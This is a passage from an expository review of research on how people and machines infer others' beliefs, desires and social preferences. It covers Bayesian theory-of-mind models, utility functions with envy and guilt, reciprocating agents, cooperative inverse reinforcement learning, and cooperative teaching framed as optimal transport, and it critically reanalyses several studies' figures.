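The researchers compared the results with people's ratings of 78 food-truck scenes and 47 astronaut scenes from the earlier studies. They also recruited 100 people, 20 for each of five sets of rules, for a game in which a player collects keys to unlock doors and reach a gem. The table shows the correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

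| Judgement | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 | LIRAS without the Bayesian engine | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gems, ordinary keys | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

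In the most informative comparison, the language model still wrote the programs but had to estimate the answers itself, without the engine. Nearly all the agreement with people on the food-truck and astronaut scenarios disappeared. The system evidently needed to do the Bayesian calculation as well as describe the situation.

The description also matters because the inference can depend on the rules for keys. In one scene, the player walks past the nearest keys towards a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, people and LIRAS infer that she probably wants gem B, since she would have taken a closer key for any other gem. If keys are reusable, the distant key also opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people and LIRAS rate the two gems about equally likely. The other models tested still rated B more likely.

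The reasoning model o3 scored slightly higher than LIRAS on terrain costs and on two of the five sets of rules for the gem game. Both language models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so we can learn little from it about current ones. LIRAS only partly answers the objection about hypotheses. It works on grids, it needs the instructions to list the possible actions, and in these tasks the question names the candidate gems or trucks. It would not generate a hypothesis about Nadia's former boss unless the description gave it some reason to.

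Another problem with every correlation in the table is that it measures only how closely a system's answers match people's. Ying and colleagues use this measure because the student and the astronaut are animations, so there is no fact about what they wanted. A system that reproduced people's mistakes would get a perfect score. Correlation also ignores overconfidence. If people rate three explanations at 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 and a model rates them at 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is exactly 1. This test suits a theory of how people attribute desires. Testing whether a machine can learn what people actually value requires observing people who independently report or otherwise reveal their beliefs and desires.

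### Deciding when to watch someone

People also use these inferences to learn about the world. If someone who knows the neighbourhood and loves coffee turns into an unfamiliar side street, there is probably a café there. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studies when learning from others in this way is worth the effort.

In their game, the player has to fetch one of three treasure chests. A barrier may block the way, and only one wizard of the right colour has the amulet that opens it. The player doesn't know which wizard that is, but a second character does. At each turn the player can watch that character take a step, for a small penalty, or move, for a larger one. The second character may want a different chest, in which case its path might not help the player.

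The model jointly infers the other character's goal and beliefs, simulates what that character may do next, and watches only if the expected saving from watching is greater than the loss. The researchers recruited 222 people, had each play ten of 54 scenarios, and excluded 16 with negative scores. Predicted and actual watching times correlated at 0.83. Watching times from two halves of the participants correlated at only 0.80, so a better model could explain little more.

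| | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Always watches until the other character stops or meets a wizard | 46.4 |
| Weighs costs but doesn't infer goals | 44.2 |
| Infers goals but doesn't weigh the cost of exploring alone | 39.4 |
| Full model | 37.2 |
| People | 37.9 |

Inferring goals accounts for most of the improvement. In one scenario, people watched for 3.9 steps on average and stopped once the other character was clearly heading for a chest that didn't help them. Adding two more wizards to another map raised the average from 2.9 steps to 7.

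This is stronger evidence than ratings of animations, because the players' own points depended on the inference. But the players were told that the other character knew where everything was, which made half the problem easy. Following someone who might be mistaken would require working out what she knows as well as what she wants.

### A neural network with separate beliefs and desires

Exact joint inference quickly requires too much computation. If each of 24 places in a town can be open or closed, a walker has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible sets of beliefs, and the observer must consider each one with every possible desire. LIRAS reduces the computation by building a small model for each scene and estimating action values with fast planning methods. Another approach is to train a neural network to infer mental states directly from behaviour, so that most of the computation happens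 once, during training.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, used a network to infer both the beliefs and desires of simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 destinations of six types. Every destination is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The network estimates her desires from ten past trips, and her beliefs from those trips and five recent ones. If she used to visit a restaurant often and has stopped, she may think it has closed. A final component predicts her destination using only the estimated desires, the estimated beliefs and her current path. Researchers can therefore edit a belief or desire and see how the prediction changes.

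They trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians and gave it the true beliefs and desires as labels. For comparison, they used a Bayesian model with built-in knowledge of how pedestrians choose routes. The table shows how often each picked the correct destination.

| | Network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pedestrians, half the path | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| New pedestrians, half the path | 36.1% | 40.4% |
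| Familiar pedestrians, whole path | 55.6% | 93.1% |

Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so the network learned something useful. It did poorly on whole paths partly because of a design flaw. It averages over all the steps, which dilutes the last one, where the pedestrian arrives.

The network handled desires far better than beliefs. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with a pure interest in another type of destination raised the predicted probability of that type by about 34 percentage points. Changing her beliefs so that she thought her destination was closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The network classified 76.1% of the belief entries correctly, but since at least 19 of the 24 places are always believed open, answering "open" every time would score at least 79%. The network did detect some false beliefs,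 which always answering "open" would miss. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point.

When Doering and colleagues edited a mental state and ran the simulator to see where a pedestrian with that state would go, the network's first choice matched in only 6% to 22% of cases. The pedestrians were simulated, so their true mental states were available for training and, unlike in the experiments with human raters, the researchers could check the answers against the truth. Nobody has such labels for real people, so the researchers suggest looking for indirect signs, such as commuters who change their route only after a disruption is announced.

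### Where the beliefs come from

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, argue that Bayesian models leave out the hardest part of understanding another mind, working out how a person came to hold her beliefs. They say these models generally take beliefs as inputs and produce false ones only by restricting what the agent can see. People also get their beliefs from other people, and how much they believe depends on whom they trust.

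Gurney and Marsella use the example of a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". Sam can't see inside. If she has only read the label, she thinks the bag contains chocolate. If a trusted friend has told her to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, she believes the friend and thinks it contains popcorn. To know what Sam thinks, an observer has to reconstruct what she has encountered, in what order and from whom. They propose that the observer builds candidate accounts of this history, checks how well each explains Sam's behaviour, and settles on one instead of keeping a probability for all of them. If the observer rejects every account, it gives less weight next time to the relationships those accounts relied on.

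The food-truck model infers beliefs, and Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that the Bayesian approach is well suited to attributing beliefs and desires jointly, so the criticism is too broad if it means that Bayesian models never infer beliefs. A Bayesian model can also handle the friend's testimony. Suppose Sam starts with even odds and thinks the friend is right 95% of the time and labels are right 80% of the time. The probability of popcorn is then $0.95\times0.2/(0.95\times0.2+0.05\times0.8)$, or 0.83. But someone has to specify in the model that the friend exists and how far Sam trusts her, and Gurney and Marsella say the models leave this work out.

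They also distinguish a false belief from having no belief at all, a distinction they think Bayesian theory of mind can't represent. The calculation for Nadia has this limitation because it treats a woman who has never thought about the side street the same as one who is convinced there is nothing in it, although a sign on the corner might be enough to bring the first one in.

Gurney and Marsella ran a simulation to show that their definitions are consistent, but they have no data from participants. They also leave open how an observer should generate or score candidate accounts, so their theory can't yet match the Bayesian models on prediction. Their criticism still matters a great deal for learning values. For example, if Sam picks up the bag, an observer who knows only about the label will conclude that she wants chocolate, while one who also knows about the friend will conclude that she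 wants popcorn.

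## Inferring how much one person cares about another

The student walking between food trucks only wanted lunch. Many choices also affect somebody else, and an observer may then want to know how much the chooser cares about that person. Social preferences are how much someone cares about others' payoffs and about inequality, as well as about their own payoff. The coin example in the first section had a single weight for this, but one weight can't separate a wish to help from a dislike of being ahead. If $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ is the other person's, a fuller utility function is

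$$U(x,y)=w_{\text{self}}\,x^{\gamma}+w_{\text{other}}\,y^{\gamma}-w_{\text{envy}}\max(y-x,0)^{\gamma}-w_{\text{guilt}}\max(x-y,0)^{\gamma}$$

The first weight is self-interest and the second is altruism. The envy term applies only when the chooser gets less than the other person, and the guilt term only when she gets more. Stanley and colleagues think the traditional label "guilt" is a misnomer, because the chooser need not have done anything wrong. Any weight can be negative. Someone with a negative altruism weight likes the other person to get less, and someone with a negative guilt weight enjoys getting more than the other person.

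The exponent $\gamma$ makes the weight of a payoff grow nonlinearly with its size. A payoff of 4 counts only 3.2 times as much as a payoff of 1 when $\gamma$ is 0.83, but 6.4 times as much when $\gamma$ is 1.34.

### Why a fixed sum hides the motive

In the standard dictator game, the chooser divides a fixed sum, so every coin she gives away also narrows or widens the gap between her share and the other player's by two coins. Suppose Ruth and Tom each divide six coins with a stranger. Both have a self-interest weight of 1 and an exponent of 1. Ruth has an altruism weight of 1.2, an envy weight of 0.6 and no guilt. Tom has a guilt weight of 0.6 and no altruism or envy.

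While Ruth is ahead, she loses 1 by giving a coin away and gains 1.2 through altruism, a net gain of 0.2. Tom also loses 1, but closing the gap by two is worth 1.2 to him, so he gains 0.2 as well. Once the split is even, giving another coin would leave each of them worse off by 1. Ruth would lose 1, gain 1.2 through altruism and lose 1.2 to envy, while Tom would lose only the coin. They will therefore behave identically in every game with a fixed sum, although Ruth cares a great deal about the stranger and Tom doesn't care at all.

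A choice between (3, 3) and (3, 5) distinguishes Ruth from Tom. The second option gives the stranger two more coins at no cost to the chooser. It is worth 1.2 more to Ruth, so with softmax choice and a rationality parameter of 1, she takes it 77% of the time. Tom is indifferent and takes it half the time. This is why Stanley and colleagues drew all four payoffs in their games at random.

### The Utility Bayesian Model

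The Utility Bayesian Model describes how an observer learns another person's weights. The observer starts with a prior that has a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. After each choice she observes, she updates the prior by Bayes's rule, using a softmax choice rule for the likelihood.

The simplest version of the model has only self-interest and altruism, and approximates the continuous range of values with a grid. The table shows one update on a very coarse grid, with self-interest fixed at 1. The chooser has just taken (3, 5) over (4, 3), giving up one coin so that the other person gets two more.

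| Altruism weight | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this choice | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | |
| Open-minded observer, before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Open-minded observer, after | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Confident observer, before | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Confident observer, after | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

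Both observers began with the same best guess, but the same evidence moved one of them five times as far.

With 21 values for each of the two weights, the grid has 441 cells, which a computer can update easily, but with seven parameters it would have 1.8 billion. A common way to avoid such a large grid is a particle filter, which keeps perhaps a few thousand candidate sets of weights, called particles. After each choice, it copies the particles that made the choice likely and drops those that made it unlikely, so the surviving particles cluster where the posterior is high. Stanley and colleagues note that people might approximate the updating in this way, and that their experiments can't show which method people use.

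The researchers first tested the model on simulated players. They paired 63 simulated observers with 15 simulated choosers, making 945 pairs, and ran each pair for 24 rounds. By the last round, the observers' estimates of altruism had a correlation of 0.886 with the choosers' true weights. The estimates were worse when choices were noisier. Over the final three rounds, observers with narrow priors reached a correlation of 0.93 with the most consistent third of choosers but only 0.80 with the most erratic third. (One heading in the paper claims that beliefs update faster when choices are noisy. The text beneath it and the regression both show the reverse.)

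These correlations show that observers learned which choosers were more altruistic but, as with the ratings of food-truck scenes, they do not show that observers accurately estimated how altruistic each chooser was.

### Predicting four programmed players

In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters choose between allocations of points to themselves and another player. The utilitarian character gave equal weight to both payoffs, the selfish one ignored the other player's, the competitive one wanted the other player to get less, and the masochistic one tried to lower its own. On each of 160 trials, participants saw a character make one choice and then predicted its choice in another game, without feedback. A single choice often revealed little. For example, three of the four characters would take an option that gave them four more points and the other player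 two fewer.

The researchers scored each model by its total loss, the sum of $-\ln p$ over all the predictions, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual answer. A lower loss is better. The table's last column converts the loss into a typical probability per answer (a geometric mean), assuming that all 83 × 160 = 13,280 predictions counted. The coin-flip row was added to the published figures.

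| Model | Total loss | Typical probability of the participant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 | 0.65 |
| Best model with a few types | about 8,470 | 0.53 |
| Coin flip | about 9,200 | 0.50 |
| Prior only, no learning | 10,684 | 0.45 |
| Last choice only, no memory | 12,058 | 0.40 |
| "Stochastic" baseline | 13,272 | 0.37 |
| Good or evil | 14,640 | 0.33 |
| Altruistic, selfish or competitive | 16,905 | 0.28 |
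| The true mix of four characters | 17,381 | 0.27 |

Something is wrong with the stochastic baseline. It is supposed to give both options equal probability, which would mean a log loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, per prediction and a total of about 9,200. The reported total is 13,272, almost exactly 1 per prediction, which is what a program would average if it picked a random number between 0 and 1 as the probability each time. Equal probabilities would produce that total only with about 19,100 predictions, far more than the experiment collected.

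Most of the competing models do worse than a real coin flip. Stanley and colleagues conclude that neither memory nor observation is enough alone, but this comparison is weak evidence because the two models they used to test it both do worse than guessing. The three hand-picked type models at the bottom also had fixed priors, while the Utility Bayesian Model could adjust its prior to each participant. A fixed prior can lead a model to give a very low probability to the answer a participant chose, and each chosen answer given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the model's loss.

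The search over other type models is a much better test. The researchers placed 25 points on a grid, treated every set of three or four points as a possible list of types, and added a sample of longer lists. They then fitted the prior of each of these more than 15,000 models to the data. The four characters' true weights all lie on the grid, so one of the models contained exactly the right types. Yet the best model, refitted to each participant, only reached a loss of about 8,470. The Utility Bayesian Model has more freedom, with about five adjustable numbers per person. A standard correction adds 1 to its loss for each number, or 415 in all, which leaves most of its lead.

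So people in this experiment probably didn't sort the characters into a handful of types. But the evidence that they used a continuous scale is weaker, because the Utility Bayesian Model did about as well with a grid of only 25 points, equivalent to 25 types. The experiment supports the claim that people make finer distinctions than good and evil, or than any three or four categories. It also had only two weights, so it can't show whether people tell altruism from guilt when they watch someone.

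### Measuring the weights of real choosers

The second experiment replaced the programmed characters with people. Seventy-three students, in groups of four to eight, took turns choosing and predicting, with eight seconds for each response. Each game was drawn at random from the 625 possible with payoffs of 1 to 5, and each student made about 120 responses. Students earned course credit regardless of their choices.

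Stanley and colleagues used these data to compare 526 utility functions (an earlier version of the paper compared 476). They built the candidates from 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether to include an exponent and whether to judge payoffs relative to the midpoint of 3. The best by their measure had seven parameters: the four weights and separate exponents for one's own payoff, the other person's payoff and the gap.

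Their measure penalises a function for having more parameters, since extra parameters always improve the fit. But it counts the seven parameters only once, although the researchers fitted a separate set to each student. A fair penalty would count all 511 parameters, seven for each of the 73 students. The next table shows the corrected scores using AIC, the milder of the paper's two penalties. Lower scores are better.

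| Best function with | Total loss | AIC as published | AIC counting every student's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 parameters | 2,764 | 5,535 | 5,967 |
| 4 parameters | 2,657 | 5,323 | 5,899 |
| 5 parameters | 2,628 | 5,267 | 5,987 |
| 7 parameters | 2,526 | 5,065 | 6,073 |

The best-scoring model now has four parameters: self-interest, altruism, one exponent, and a single weight on inequality in either direction. BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, would favour an even simpler model. The experiment therefore doesn't justify fitting separate weights for envy and guilt, or three exponents, to each student.

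The case for some curvature is much stronger. A classic function with linear weights on the two payoffs ranked only 273rd out of 526. Another function, which fixed self-interest at 1 and used its second parameter for an exponent, fitted far better. Both functions have two parameters, so the penalty for extra parameters doesn't affect the comparison.

Here are the average weights from the seven-parameter function, with the weights that predictors expected other people to have before they had seen any choices:

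| | Choosers' weights | Predictors' starting expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The paper's main finding is that people weigh their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, on average. This average covers only 30 of the 73 students, after the researchers excluded those with a negative weight on either payoff. It is also an average of ratios, so a few extreme values can raise it substantially. For example, ratios of 2, 3 and 22 average nine. Among the same 30 students, the weight on their own payoff made up an average of 75.5% of the two weights combined, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one. The earlier version of the paper also reported a ratio of about three.

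### Two sets of weights, the same choices

A deeper problem with asking how many times more someone values her own payoff than a stranger's is that different weights can give the same utility. Let $x$ be a person's own payoff and $y$ the stranger's. Tom has a self-interest weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.6, and puts no weight on the stranger's payoff. Una has a self-interest weight of 0.4, altruism and envy weights of 0.6, and no guilt. When they are ahead, Tom's utility is $x-0.6(x-y)=0.4x+0.6y$, which is the same as Una's. When they are behind, Tom's utility is $x$, and Una's is $0.4x+0.6y-0.6(y-x)$, which also equals $x$.

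With an exponent of 1, Tom and Una will make the same choice in all 625 games, even though Tom gives the stranger no weight and Una gives the stranger more weight than herself. No payoffs can distinguish Tom from Una, although random payoffs could distinguish him from Ruth. Stanley and colleagues say that splitting inequality into envy and guilt makes the two weights separately measurable. This is true when the function has no separate altruism term, but not when self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt can all vary.

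Exponents other than 1 break the tie, and the seven-parameter function has three exponents. In a simulation based on the students' fitted parameters, the method recovered the average guilt weight with almost no bias. But that simulation assumes the fitted exponents are right, and two of the three are the parameters the method recovers worst, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.37 between true and fitted values. To keep the fitting stable, the researchers also added a small penalty that pulls self-interest towards 1 and altruism towards 0. When the choices barely distinguish Tom from Una, this penalty will favour Tom. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards similarly affected the estimate of how much Maya disliked the park.

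This weakens three of the paper's most striking claims. The first is that guilt outweighs envy, contrary to most earlier research. The researchers checked this by comparing an envious agent with a guilty one, using linear utilities. The guilty agent fitted better where self-interest was high and altruism low, and the envious agent fitted better where self-interest was low and altruism high. The example of Tom and Una shows why we should expect this whatever people are like, since each guilty agent makes the same choices as an envious agent with less self-interest and more altruism. The second claim, that a third of choosers are spiteful, depends on the sign of the altruism weight, and exchanging some self-interest for altruism can change that sign without changing any choices. The third claim concerns the difference between the two columns in the table. Predictors expected less self-interest,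 more altruism, more envy and less guilt, and Una differs from Tom in the same ways.

An observer can learn from the choices how someone trades off the two payoffs when ahead and when behind. Tom and Una would both give up a coin to get the stranger two more when they are ahead, but neither would give up anything when behind. Stanley and colleagues suggest that "guilt" is better understood as conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others up to one's own level and no further. This reading fits the data whichever labels we use, and it would be enough for many practical purposes. For example, the observer doesn't need to choose between Tom's motives and Una's to predict whether someone will help a person who is worse off.

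The students could also expect to meet again, so they may have chosen generously in the hope of a later return, or meanly as a punishment. The researchers admit this and restrict their claims to how people treat anonymous strangers.

### Social value orientation and driving

Psychologists often use a simpler measure called social value orientation, which describes how someone prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. Older versions sort people into categories such as prosocial, selfish and competitive, while newer ones use a continuous scale. *Social value orientation and college students' aggressive behaviors* describes the trait as very stable across time and situations. The Overcooked players shared more after a minute with a helpful bot, which is hard to reconcile with such stability unless only their behaviour changed, not the underlying trait.

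In 2019, Schwarting and co-authors brought social value orientation to self-driving cars. They represented each human driver's orientation as an angle $\varphi$, so that the driver's utility is

$$U=\cos(\varphi)\,R_{\text{self}}+\sin(\varphi)\,R_{\text{other}}$$

An angle $\varphi$ of 0° represents pure self-interest, 45° gives both people equal weight, and a negative angle is competitive. Suppose that letting another car merge costs a driver 1 second and saves the other driver 3. Letting it in is worthwhile to the first driver if $3\sin\varphi>\cos\varphi$, which holds for angles above about 18°.

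The car observes how other drivers move, estimates their angles, and predicts what each driver will do given what the others are likely to do. The researchers studied lane merges and unprotected left turns, using simulations and recordings of real traffic. They reported that including the angle reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%. This helps a car decide whether a gap will stay open, and since the car needs only a prediction for that, Tom and Una's problem hardly matters. The angle is less convincing as a measurement of how much drivers care about each other. A driver who brakes for a merging car may be generous or may just be afraid of a collision, and if the rest of the reward function misrepresents caution, the estimated angle will be wrong too.

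### Cooperating with those who would cooperate

An agent can also use such inferences to decide whom to care about. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff fully, and values each other player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

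$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\,B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the probability agent $i$ assigns to agent $j$ being of its own type. Suppose Bob is such an agent and can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3. Helping is worth $3B-1$ to him, so he helps if $B$ is above one third. He starts with $B = 0.5$ and assigns 0.25 to each of two other types, a selfish player and an unconditional altruist.

If Alice goes first and gives nothing, Bob has to consider that she may have meant to give but slipped. If slips happen 2.5% of the time, his belief that she is a fellow Reciprocator falls to 0.05 and he stops helping. If they happen 30% of the time, it falls only to 0.375 and he still helps. The agent needs no separate rule for forgiveness, because the likelihood already accounts for errors.

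But the same refusal means something else if Bob refused first. A Reciprocator in Alice's position would have concluded that Bob was selfish and therefore withheld help. With slips at 2.5%, Bob's belief would now rise to 0.66. To infer this, Bob has to represent what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this infinite regress by having the agent keep one set of beliefs based on everything both players have seen, and use it as its model of what the other player believes.

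They tested the agent in evolutionary simulations with ten players. In each new game, with randomly drawn payoffs, one player could give up some payoff, or sometimes nothing, to give another a larger benefit. Players were more likely to copy the types of players with higher payoffs. Selfish players dominated when each pair played fewer than three games. With three or more games, the Reciprocator was the most common type, and with nine, it remained more common than selfish players at error rates below 30%.

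It also succeeded when players never met twice, as long as enough of their actions were public. In that setting, mistakes in observing actions did more damage than mistakes in carrying them out. With every action public, selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions, because the players' beliefs about one another then diverged without their knowing it.

The researchers also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. This let them add classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Cooperation among the classic strategies broke down once the error rate passed 10%, but the Reciprocator still outperformed them at two to three times that rate, partly because it uses the whole history of play and they use only the previous round.

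In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) reach a related result with the Centipede Game, where two players take turns either ending the game or passing to let the pot grow. Strategies that involve reasoning only a limited number of steps ahead can evolve in this game under certain conditions, one of which is that players sometimes make mistakes in their reasoning.

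Neither result shows that human cooperation evolved this way. The Reciprocator chooses from a short list of possible types that always includes the correct one, whereas people in the first experiment of Stanley and colleagues predicted others' choices as if they had a much finer scale in mind. The Reciprocator's concern for others is also oddly narrow, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". As it becomes sure that someone is an unconditional altruist, its belief that they are of its own type falls to zero, and so does the weight it puts on their welfare.

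## Learning values from someone who wants to be understood

When Nadia walked past the café, she wasn't trying to tell anyone what she liked. People often behave differently when they know somebody is learning from them. Ho and Griffiths point out that people adapt their behaviour to the system they are dealing with, and a learner that ignores this can misread them.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person cross a park. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always fine, but not whether walking on the grass is. The two routes are equally good, so someone who doesn't mind the grass and only wants to get across takes each route half the time. Someone who wants the robot to learn that the grass is fine always walks on it. Milli and Dragan call the first person "literal" and the second, who acts in order to teach, "pedagogic".

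Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits and sees the person take the pavement. If she is literal, the probability that the grass is off limits rises to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. If she is pedagogic and chose her route to teach the robot, it can be certain that the grass is off limits, because she would have walked on the grass if it were fine.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

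Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find two flaws in trying to build a helpful robot by having it watch a person, learn her reward function and adopt it. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone making her morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. And someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where she keeps the spare supplies or what to do if the pot has stood too long on the hotplate.

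They therefore model learning as a game for two players, a human and a robot. The reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. She knows $\theta$, while the robot has only a prior over it. On each turn both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies solves

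$$\max_{\pi^H,\pi^R}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Because the robot's payoff is the human's reward, both gain when the robot tries to find out what she wants and she helps it. The designer doesn't need to add a separate reward for teaching or asking questions.

In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each.

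| She makes | Worth of her items | Worth of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same trade benefits her whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A person acting alone would have a reason to make one of each only if she were exactly indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that the best reply to a robot that expects expert behaviour can differ from expert behaviour. Experienced users are therefore likely to violate a designer's assumption that they will simply do the task well.

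The lesson gets the robot to act well but doesn't teach it the exact value of $\theta$. If the person makes one of each item, a robot that expects expert behaviour will conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. This error doesn't affect the choice of office supplies, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know the person's values for another purpose.

For longer tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a demonstration $\tau$:

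$$\max_\tau\ \phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-\eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals of the demonstration, and $\phi_\theta$ the average totals that the robot would expect from someone with those values. The first term rewards doing the task well, the second rewards being easy to interpret, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. On a map with two attractive areas, a demonstrator who follows this rule visits both, whereas an expert walks to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other.

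The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions, with a maximum-entropy learner as the robot. The instructive demonstrations led to better inferences and behaviour with both three and ten features. They worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

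Programs played both parts in these simulations, so the results show what an ideal teacher could achieve rather than what people do. Computing the best pair of policies also requires the players to agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is infeasible in reality.

### Rounds of mutual reasoning

The park example shows what happens when teacher and learner each take account of the other. Let V1 be the values of someone who thinks the grass is off limits, and V2 the values of someone who is happy to walk on either surface. Taking the pavement (action 1) fits both V1 and V2, while walking on the grass (action 2) fits only V2. V1 and V2 are equally likely at the start.

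A literal person with V2 takes action 1 half the time, so a literal learner who sees action 1 gives V1 a probability of 2/3 and V2 a probability of 1/3. If the learner sees action 2, it gives V2 a probability of 1. Now suppose that the person anticipates this and chooses each action in proportion to how well it would get her values across. If she holds V2, she takes action 1 with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 1/4. A learner who knows this gives V1 a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5. They can continue in the same way:

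| Round | Chance that someone with V2 takes action 1 | Probability of V1 after action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| $k$ | $1/(2k)$ | $2k/(2k+1)$ |

The probability tends to 1 but takes 50 rounds to reach 99%. Nobody reasons through that many rounds, but a person can reach the same conclusion in one step by reasoning that a teacher who was happy with the grass would have walked on it.

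Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, 2019) use the same two-by-two case. Their learner starts by treating the two values that fit action 1 as equally likely, so their sequence runs 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, with the same limit. They prove that the rounds converge for any table of actions and values in which every action fits at least one value and every value fits at least one action.

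### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least total cost. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge introduced it in 1781 as the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort.

Suppose two bakeries each bake half of a town's bread and two cafés each buy half. Delivering to the café next door costs nothing, and delivering to the far one costs 1 per unit of bread. The bakeries' shares and the cafés' shares are the marginals. A coupling is a table of how much bread goes from each bakery to each café, with row totals that match what the bakeries bake and column totals that match what the cafés buy. In the cheapest coupling, each bakery supplies its neighbour. (The least total cost also measures how different two distributions are, and is the basis of the Wasserstein distance.)

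Most applications add a term that favours spreading the deliveries out. If $C_{ij}$ is the cost of sending a unit from $i$ to $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount sent, the problem becomes

$$\min_P\ \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}-\frac{1}{\lambda}H(P)$$

where $P$ must have the required marginals and $H(P)=-\sum P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$ is its entropy. With $\lambda=1$, each bakery sends 73% of its bread next door and 27% to the far café. With $\lambda=5$, it sends 99% next door, and with $\lambda$ close to 0 it divides the bread almost equally.

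Sinkhorn scaling solves this problem by starting with the table $e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}$ and rescaling each row to have the right total. This generally spoils the column totals, so it then rescales the columns, which spoils the row totals again. It repeats the two steps until both sets of totals are right.

The rounds of reasoning in the park follow this procedure. The person's step rescales each column of a table with actions as rows and values as columns, and the learner's step rescales each row. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, show that this holds in general. A teacher who wants to convey the value $h_j$ by the action $d_i$ faces the cost

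$$C_{ij}=-\log P_L(h_j\mid d_i)+S(d_i)$$

where $P_L$ is the learner's probability and $S$ is the expense of the action. An action is therefore cheap if it is easy to perform and leads the learner to the right conclusion. With $\lambda=1$ and no expense, $e^{-C_{ij}}$ is simply the learner's probability, and scaling the table gives the best teaching plan. The learner's best plan comes from the same calculation with the roles reversed.

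The result brings together several earlier models, which differ mainly in how many rounds they compute and in the value of $\lambda$. For example, Wang and colleagues classify the naïve utility calculus as a single-round model.

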